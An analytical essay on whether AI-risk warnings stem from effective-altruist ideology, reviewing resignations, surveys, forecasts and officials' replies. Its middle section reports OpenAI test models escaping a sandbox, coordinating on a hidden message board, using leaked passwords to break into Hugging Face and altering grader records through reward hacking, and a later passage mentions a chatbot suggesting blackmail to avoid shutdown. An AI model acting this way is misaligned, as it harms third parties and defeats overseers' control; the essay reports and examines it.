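Agreement among Anthropic's staff is much better evidence of what they believe than of whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% is a forecast, and colleagues who formed their views together don't provide independent confirmation of it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, can accept this account of what the staff believe and still think they are wrong.

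Anthropic's alignment lead also admitted that the company lacks a clear solution for aligning such powerful systems with human values, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). He is in a good position to know, and his employer would rather he could say the opposite. The admission does not show that catastrophe is likely, since researchers may find a solution in time or the systems may prove easier to control than he fears. But it is a claim about the current state of the research, which people with no ties to effective altruism can check by asking Anthropic what methods it has and testing whether they work.

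## Evidence from outside the community

If AI employees give warnings only because of a worldview they share with effective altruists, most people who never belonged to that community should not share their worries, and the companies' own records should not support those worries. If the danger is as plain as some of these employees think, capable outsiders who look at it closely should come to see it too.

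A fair test has to sort people by the ties they had before they gave their warnings. Anyone who fears an AI catastrophe is by definition a "doomer", so a critic who sorts people by that label will never find a warning from outside the group. Past jobs, grants and friendships are a better guide, although someone with no known ties may have unpublished ones.

### Insiders from elsewhere

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades working on neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. In May 2023 he left Google after ten years, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had believed machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do. One of his reasons is that many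 copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly, which human brains can't do. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

Hinton's career began three decades before effective altruism did, so critics can't plausibly say that the movement taught him how to think about AI. But his warning is a forecast, not an allegation of misconduct, and he said that Google had acted responsibly, so his warning doesn't support anyone's accusation against a company. He has also made forecasts that turned out wrong. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years, and hospitals are still training them. LeCun, who knows the technology as well as Hinton does, puts the risk of extinction close to zero. Hinton's example shows that a leading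 expert can come to fear extinction without the movement's influence, but it doesn't show that leading experts generally share that fear.

Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had spent nearly four years at OpenAI, said in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. Whether he was right does not depend on whether AI will ever become dangerous. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Balaji's allegation together with the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led a team on AI policy, and wrote that both raised serious questions about OpenAI's methods and culture. They may well have, but they were not two warnings of the same danger.

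Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they thought it had nothing to sell them, and that a company living on advertising would be tempted to exploit what they had said. She did not object to advertising itself. A determined critic could draw an irrelevant connection between her and the AI safety world, because she once wrote a paper on funding public goods with Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, who later gave a fortune to a group that campaigns on AI risk. Links of this kind are easy to find for almost anyone who works in technology.

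The following month Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, left over the company's agreement with the Defense Department. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she stepped down on "principle". She worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are things people might do with AI rather than things AI might do by itself.

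Balaji, Hitzig and Kalinowski therefore lend some support to Jan Leike's judgment that OpenAI put products ahead of caution, but not to a forecast of extinction. The three had different jobs and different worries, yet each thought the company had gone ahead with something it should have stopped to consider. Tech Brew (2026) similarly thought that the run of resignations that February pointed to a bigger ethical problem. But people who leave large companies often complain that money came first, and those who thought OpenAI had behaved well had no reason to write an essay about it.

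### David Robinson

David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is the closest to a clean test. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his essay explaining why he left. He described his colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, at a company that sprints from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

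Robinson's main argument is about OpenAI's method of releasing a system, watching for problems and then repairing its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The same argument would apply to a chemical plant, and following it requires no theory of superintelligence.

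The political journalist Josh Marshall distrusts both AI's boosters and its doomers, and had been looking for an insider he could believe. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he says that Robinson seems to come from Washington and its think tanks rather than the rationalist and effective-altruist community. He also says that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 with doubts much like Marshall's own. After three years there, Robinson could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong.

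Someone who knew Robinson's views in 2023 would not have predicted this statement, so it is stronger evidence than another warning from someone who was already worried. But it is a much weaker statement than Coxon's or Kokotajlo's, because someone who is no longer sure that an argument is wrong may still think it is probably wrong.

Robinson's testimony also has limits. He is not a programmer. His job was to turn what the engineers knew into documents that outsiders could understand, so he saw firsthand how much time the company allowed for safety work, but he learned what the models could do largely from colleagues. Marshall suspects that anyone who works somewhere for three years will absorb some of its assumptions, and he thought he heard a few when Robinson talked about "rogue behavior". If so, Robinson did get part of his view from the people around him, though later in life than the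 critics suppose. He also cited OpenAI's failure to contain its own models that summer, which was already public.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin also reports that the company shelved a model's launch that week because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Both Robinson's supporters and OpenAI's can cite this episode, because the model failed but the company had tested it and acted on the result.

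### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that an autonomous AI had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of separate actions over a weekend, which the company reconstructed from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose AI it was, but five days later OpenAI said that the AI was its own.

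OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can find and use weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see the most they could do, and had put them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. They could reach one service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages.

OpenAI later published a technical report that traces the trouble to May. During training, one model needed a file it could not reach and left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other model had it. Other models found the note and began leaving their own. By the end of May, they were exchanging information on an improvised message board, and some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.

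OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, engineers found that the models had taken over its administration. They shut it down, repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, but the models found another way out the next day.

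They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They found passwords that Hugging Face users had left in public and used them to get into the company's systems. There they ran their own code on 41 worker processes on its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

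In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The technical report explains why they went so far. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the models discussed on their message board. During earlier training, models had sometimes been rewarded for answers they got by cheating, which taught them to cheat more. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it has been a familiar problem for a decade.

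The companies' evidence is unusually good. OpenAI had strong reasons to hide the missed alarms, although it might also want to publicize how capable its models are. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked important findings. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to assess the models' behavior, belong to the AI safety world, but Hugging Face had its own log and had published its account before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Many worried insiders would recommend nearly the opposite, so it would be hard to accuse him of helping their campaign.

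### Which warnings the incident supports

The incident supports the complaints about carelessness most directly. OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. That fits what Robinson wrote in October and makes Leike's 2024 complaint somewhat more believable, although OpenAI may have become careless in the two years since. Calcalist reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the dangers of its models, within days of disclosing the break-in. The break-in also slightly supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier complaint that OpenAI protected its research poorly, because human spies might have used the same holes that the company's own models did. It has no bearing on why OpenAI fired him.

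It also supports instrumental convergence, an idea that AI safety writers had argued for from theory. The idea is that a capable AI will tend to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as access, resources and its own survival. These models collected passwords and took over a server without being told to, because it helped them pass a test. That is evidence against dismissing the prediction as science fiction because of who made it. But the models sought only access and resources. They were found to be fixed on the test, which counts against any suggestion that they were trying to preserve themselves or had plans of their own.

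OpenAI's findings give mixed support to Coxon's claim that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI found that its models had tried to fool the automatic grader by erasing or altering records of what they had done. It found little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The models wrote openly about their tricks in their chains of thought, the notes in which they reason before they act, so someone reading those notes could have caught them. The incident doesn't show that models behave well only when they know someone is watching.

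The incident is weak evidence for the forecasts of extinction, and it leaves Kokotajlo's 70% about as hard to assess as it was before. A sceptic can say that the models hacked because OpenAI asked them to, took away their safeguards, set them impossible tasks and gave them a shared password. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it gave them ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. A worried reader can answer that a more capable model might do much more harm in the next outlier. Calcalist mentions reports of similar behavior by models from Anthropic and Meta, which make it harder to attribute the behavior entirely to one company's mistakes.

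### What AI researchers think

Many AI researchers who have never worked at OpenAI or Anthropic work on safety without thinking about extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, narrowed about 2,800 candidate papers to 383, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes a system fail, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, such as an AI that resists correction or rewrites its own code. Concern about AI safety is clearly not confined to one movement, but this literature gives the more dramatic warnings little support. The review stopped in November 2023 and left out the web forums where the movement publishes much of its work, so it could not have found many of the papers that critics have in mind.

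AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest survey bearing on this dispute in autumn 2023. It invited people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Yet about two-thirds also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

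If only effective altruists worried about extinction, these numbers should have been close to zero. They don't prove that the worry is justified, since people who are good at building AI may be bad at predicting its effects on the world. For example, when AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the median answer was 2047, but it was 2116 for the nearly identical question of when machines could do every job.

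The response rate also matters. Suppose 40% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction. If everyone who ignored the survey would have given less, the true share is 6%, and if they would all have given at least that much, it is 91%. The true share is surely somewhere in between, but nobody knows whether the people who didn't answer were more or less worried than those who did. AI Impacts also has ties to the movement, since it was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for years. It published its questions and numbers, so others can check them for bias, and its ties therefore matter less than if it had reported only its impressions of researchers' opinions.

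### The two clusters

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers formed two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other tended to see advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and power. The two clusters shared some opinions. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic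 risks, though 43% also thought these risks are generally overstated.

This is a problem for anyone who dismisses one side because its members share a worldview. If holding opinions that go together is a sign of ideology, the sceptics show that sign too. An engineer who assumes that AI is a tool will see the Hugging Face incident as a badly configured test, just as reliably as a rationalist will see it as the work of a rogue agent.

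Field found, more controversially, that people who knew less about AI safety worried less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not having read the research.

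Knowing about instrumental convergence may make people less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation between the two was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Knowing the vocabulary is also partly a sign of contact with the AI safety community. One of the four terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and few people come across it without reading his work or his followers'. People who can explain what "succussion" means are more likely than others to believe in homeopathy, but that doesn't mean doctors reject homeopathy because they don't know the word. With vaccines, knowledge probably does change people's views, and those who can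 explain herd immunity are right to be less afraid. The survey doesn't show whether AI safety is more like homeopathy or vaccines in this respect.

In a small experiment within the same survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. One was an extract from Aschenbrenner's paper, and another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the arguments should have had more effect, though people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

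The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the study. There were probably just seven safety researchers, since every average he reports for that group is a whole number of sevenths. They also knew less than the other respondents about ordinary machine learning, so a critic can reverse his conclusion and suggest that safety researchers worry because they understand real systems less well.

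### The forecasting tournament

The critics' best statistics come from people who forecast for a living, or at least for prizes. The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers predicted events such as elections and wars, and gave the name "superforecasters" to those who did best. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, brought 89 superforecasters together with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made predictions alone, then discussed them in teams for several months, with money for those who were accurate and persuasive. For AI, the median forecasts at the end were:

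| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to an effective-altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So a group with an excellent forecasting record, few ties to the movement and no job in AI to protect looked at the arguments for months and mostly found the danger small. The arithmetic of shared sources suggests that one independent outsider's view can be stronger evidence than another colleague's, so the views of these 89 superforecasters deserve a good deal of attention.

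Discussion didn't close the gap. In 2023 the institute tried again, asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. The two groups also looked for events in the next few years that would bring their estimates together. The best they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Critics can fairly say that people behave this way when their conclusions come from background beliefs and not from evidence.

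But both groups behaved this way, and the sceptics changed their views no more than the worried did. The sceptics also have a worldview, in which the world usually changes slowly and predictions of doom usually fail. That outlook has served superforecasters well on questions about the next year or so, when dramatic events are rare, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The two groups were also closer than they looked. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried put it at about 40%, so much of their disagreement was about speed.

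In the first results, both groups had underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The tournament included questions about how soon AI would reach certain test scores, and the institute checked the forecasts in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 9% chance to what happened, and the experts about 25%. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

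This weakens the superforecasters' authority on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it is unlikely to cause extinction. The institute also found no clear connection between individual participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much they worried about the long term. If the more worried participants had better judgment in general, their short-term forecasts should have been more accurate.

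Moskovitz's foundation pays for most of the institute's work, so a critic who distrusts everything the movement funds would have to give up the best figures supporting his own view. It makes more sense to ask which results the funder would have liked. The gap between experts and superforecasters is embarrassing for people who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, so the funding makes that result more credible, if anything. The later finding, that sceptics had underestimated AI, suits the funder better and calls for more caution, but anyone can compare the dates of the forecasts with the date of the Olympiad.

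Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from ideology rather than knowledge of AI, because people with more of one tended to have more of the other. Someone making the assumption least favorable to the warners could attribute the whole gap to ideology and divide the odds in any effective altruist's forecast by eight. That would reduce Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade to a little over 1%.

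## When the label takes the place of an answer

Someone who thinks that even this reduced estimate is too high has to explain why, and calling Hubinger an effective altruist a second time doesn't explain it. Three questions help to tell whether a critic has answered a warning or only labelled the person who gave it:

1. Has the critic stated the claim they reject?
2. Would the reply still work if the speaker had no ties to the movement?
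3. Has the critic said what evidence would change their mind?

Suppose an engineer warns a town that the bolts in its bridge are cracking. The mayor could reply that the engineer belongs to a cycling club that wants cars off the bridge. That may be true, but it doesn't address the bolts, it wouldn't answer the same warning from an engineer who drives, and it leaves the town not knowing what would persuade her to close the bridge. She could instead reply that inspectors X-rayed the bolts in May and found no cracks, and that she will close the bridge if a new X-ray shows one. She could still be wrong, because the inspectors may have been careless, but the town can check by X-raying the bolts again.

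The questions are too strict for some cases. If the town has only the engineer's word for the cracks, the mayor may fairly mention the cycling club, as long as she says which of his statements she doubts. Many warnings would also do badly on these questions. Someone who says AI will probably kill everyone, and can't say what would make them less afraid, is no more open to correction than a critic who just says "doomer".

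### Officials' statements in September 2026

The Defense Department used the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" without naming any claim it rejected, then promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT", as Forlini quotes it. Apart from the reference to effective altruism, the message is only a boast about dominance, and no finding about AI could count against that. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in its memes. A meme has little room for an argument, so it is fairer to look at what officials said elsewhere.

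At a conference two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning. According to The Next Web, he said it was easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop and described the post as everyone's fears in one well-written tweet. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". He didn't say in either remark which of Coxon's statements was false. He was right that the fears were familiar, but that doesn't make them unfounded. His department was also fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of its models, which is a reason to discount his opinion of the company's staff a little.

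President Trump was clearer than his officials about which claim he rejected. "The robots will not be taking over," he told a technology conference by telephone on September 14. He would presumably deny that claim whoever made it, but he gave no reason to believe his denial. The same day he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and listed them as hoaxes alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments, as Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

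Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. It is a good question, but it conflicts with what his allies claim. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's supporters in technology accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. If the rules would cripple Anthropic, profit doesn't explain why its leaders want them.

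David Sacks, an investor who chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave two very different responses in the same week. On X he wrote that Anthropic's share sale must be paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims, as Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026) reported on September 10. On his podcast he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

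The demand for an investigation is a much better response. It treats Coxon's claims as things that could be true or false, it would make sense even if Coxon had never heard of effective altruism, and the result could change people's minds. Investigators could check what he reported about the models, though not his forecast. Sacks may also have wanted to hurt a company that his side was already attacking, but that doesn't make an investigation a bad idea. Anthropic declined to comment on his post and sold its shares in November.

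Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's best-known attack is older than the others and concerns a different dispute. Forlini quotes his phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" beside the September statements, but Peacock (2026), in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, reproduces the original post, which dates from February 27, so it was not a reply to the warning that came six months later. Hegseth was demanding full access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused because it was worried about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. He rejected a company's right to limit lawful military use of its product. That objection would apply whatever the company's ideology, so his reference to effective altruism only added an insult.

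The longest attack was a memo that circulated in the White House in late September. A political adviser to Trump who does not work there wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but does not directly tie Dario Amodei to any of them. It mainly attacks the movement's aims. Voters could reasonably use it to decide whether they want effective altruists running the country, but people can have the wrong priorities and still be right about AI.

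A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and that their claims about AI safety are "also bullshit". The donor rightly treated the movement's beliefs and its claims about AI as separate, but gave no reason for rejecting either.

### China and the free market

The administration also had real arguments, mainly that slowing down would give up America's lead over China. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether the people giving the warnings have ties to effective altruism. Evidence could weaken it, such as evidence that inspectors could reliably verify a joint slowdown.

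But the argument about China is an objection to slowing down and doesn't address the warning of danger. Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as losing the lead, and that slowing down would prevent the catastrophe but create a 20% chance of losing the lead. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should keep racing, and one who puts it at 1% should slow down. Both accept everything the administration says about China but disagree about the danger, so the administration can't use China to avoid discussing that danger.

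The argument is also strong against a pause by American companies alone, but weaker against an international effort. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to support an international effort, so an official answering them would have to explain why China would refuse, cheat or benefit more. Trump rejected an international slowdown, Forlini reports, at a time when a slowdown also threatened a stock market that AI shares had pushed up.

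Michael argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. This is plausible for many harms. A company whose chatbot invents legal cases will lose lawyers as customers, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. Markets work less well when the product harms someone who never bought it. Hugging Face was not the customer in the test that led OpenAI's models to break into its systems, so it could not have prevented the break-in by choosing another supplier. Lawsuits and insurance can make companies pay for such damage, but not if humanity goes extinct. Michael could have given Coxon a useful answer by explaining how these pressures would work on a company racing its rivals.

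No official named the evidence that would change the administration's mind, but events had already changed its policy that year. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models for review. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compared the result to the system Democrats had set up under Biden. In June, Trump issued an order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads both as a turn towards caution, although faster adoption of advanced AI is also a stated goal of both.

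The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, thinks Mythos, an Anthropic model, alerted the government to AI's risks to society. If she is right, officials responded to what a model could do, which suggests that demonstrations would persuade them better than forecasts. "Hoax" is also an odd word for the whole subject, since the government had begun checking models for danger four months before Trump used the word.

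### Replies that address the danger

Gary Marcus's objection that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans does much better on the three questions. He considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, so he wasn't defending AI in general. He stated the claim he rejected, his objection doesn't depend on who Coxon is, and a realistic scenario would answer it.

People who warn of extinction from AI can reply that a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't say which moves will beat him, but can be confident that he will lose. If future AI is much more capable than people, they may likewise be unable to foresee how it would win. But this reply would excuse anyone giving the warning from ever describing a route to extinction, and a conflict with AI, unlike a chess game, doesn't need to have a loser. Some people live on remote islands, and for a long time an AI would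 need factories, power and people to maintain them. A better answer to Marcus would describe one route in enough detail for biologists or engineers to criticize it, though publishing a workable route could be dangerous.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends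 in superintelligence.

Even a reader who disagrees with Kapoor and his co-authors can tell what evidence would count against them. Their case would be weaker if the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks closed, or if large organisations rebuilt themselves around AI within months. Their argument is most doubtful when applied to AI that acts without permission. Hugging Face did not have to retrain its staff before OpenAI's models could enter its servers. Kapoor and his co-authors can answer that such cases are why they call society's resilience the most neglected defense, since a company with better security would suffer less from any intruder.

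Their reply also gives worried employees a claim they can dispute with evidence. Someone at an AI company who thinks organisations are adapting faster than this could publish figures from inside the company. They couldn't answer the word "Americanism" that way, because it contains no claim for figures to contradict.

### Experiments on personal attacks

Critics may use labels because they work. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states. Each person read 12 scientific claims mixed with 12 decoys, which hid the study's purpose. The claims were invented or obscure so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. In one, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

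Six of the 12 claims appeared alone. The other six each came with a different criticism, and Barnes and colleagues rotated the pairings between versions of the questionnaire. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the researcher behind it. The team then measured how far each criticism moved ratings from the average the same claim received alone.

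| What participants read about the scientist or the study | Loss of support, students | Loss of support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
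| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms lowered support by moderate amounts that did not differ reliably. The last two had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected purely personal attacks to do less damage than attacks on the data. Telling people that Dr. Martinez had consulted for the foot powder's maker lowered support for his claim about as much as telling them that his study had no control group.

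The participants could not check the study, and past fabrication is an excellent reason to distrust a scientist, so this doesn't show that they were foolish. But a critic can draw the cynical lesson that finding out who paid for a study may take five minutes, and the public may react to that in the same way as to a flaw that took work to find.

The experiments also suggest that labels would work best when they attack honesty or motives, since those attacks succeeded and attacks on competence failed. Officials who say effective altruists prefer foreigners to citizens are attacking motives. But Barnes and colleagues never tested an accusation of ideology, so their results don't show what effect the label "effective altruist" has.

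The adult experiment repeated the student one and showed the same pattern, but the same team ran both. The closest later evidence comes from a different line of work. Hicks and Lobato, at the University of California, Merced, repeated another team's experiment on whether scientists lose trust by disclosing the social or political values behind their work. They found no evidence that disclosure reduced trust, or that it earned extra trust from people who shared the scientist's values. The scientist's conclusion did affect trust. That is mildly encouraging for an employee who wonders whether to mention a past grant from the movement. But people may react quite differently if they hear about the grant from an opponent instead of the employee, and an experiment comparing the two using real AI warnings would be cheap to run.

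### Paid voices on both sides

Some of the people who attack "doomers" online appear to be paid for it. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Some of the articles attacked AI doomers, many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and only three urged caution about AI.

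The investigation relied on links that sent readers through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many then led to pages with "urban_legend" in the address. Urban Legend is a marketing firm that pays people for clicks. An old copy of its software contained its payment terms, and one influencer who had posted more than a hundred such links publicly invited others to sign up and get paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

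The evidence about the marketing firm is stronger than the evidence about its clients. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks, but that doesn't prove the group paid for the campaigns. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns on AI safety and has a motive to embarrass these people, but readers can follow the links themselves instead of relying on its word.

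Supporters of AI safety also pay for attention. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, got about 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos over 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on one paid collaboration. Over the previous decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to get elite institutions to take extinction seriously.

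Some of this sacrifices accuracy for attention. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. But people who are paid to post about AI risk don't always agree with their sponsors. The science presenter Hank Green made a paid post with ControlAI and still told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

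Sponsorship can also hide who is behind a message. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Humans First, a campaign for careful regulation led by a longtime Trump supporter, was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Readers have as much reason to want to know that as to know who hired the influencers.

A listener can ignore the paid posts on both sides, because someone who would praise or attack AI for a fee whatever the facts adds no evidence. But those posts don't weaken other evidence, such as Hugging Face's log of the break-in or Marcus's objection. Paying one person to repeat a claim also doesn't turn another person's testimony into advertising. An employee who ran an AI company's tests has first-hand knowledge that an influencer with no access to them lacks, even if a donor would gladly fund both.

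In 2025 Sacks made the more testable claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about godlike AI, and that this "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms (Fortune, 2025).

The Ipsos poll fits his theory badly. It found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, so Americans were not unusual among rich countries. Ipsos had found 35% in the United States two years earlier, which means Americans became slightly more favorable toward AI in the years when, by his theory, the money was turning them against it. Funding may have changed what politicians and journalists discuss, and that would be easier to show. Sacks deserves some credit for citing a number, because it allowed others to check his claim.

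### The public and the staff

The officials' campaign did not visibly calm the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after the campaign began, in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also thinks that hostility to AI seems to have grown. But this doesn't show whether the campaign backfired, because in the same weeks Coxon's warning spread and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Without the campaign, the poll figure might have been lower or higher.

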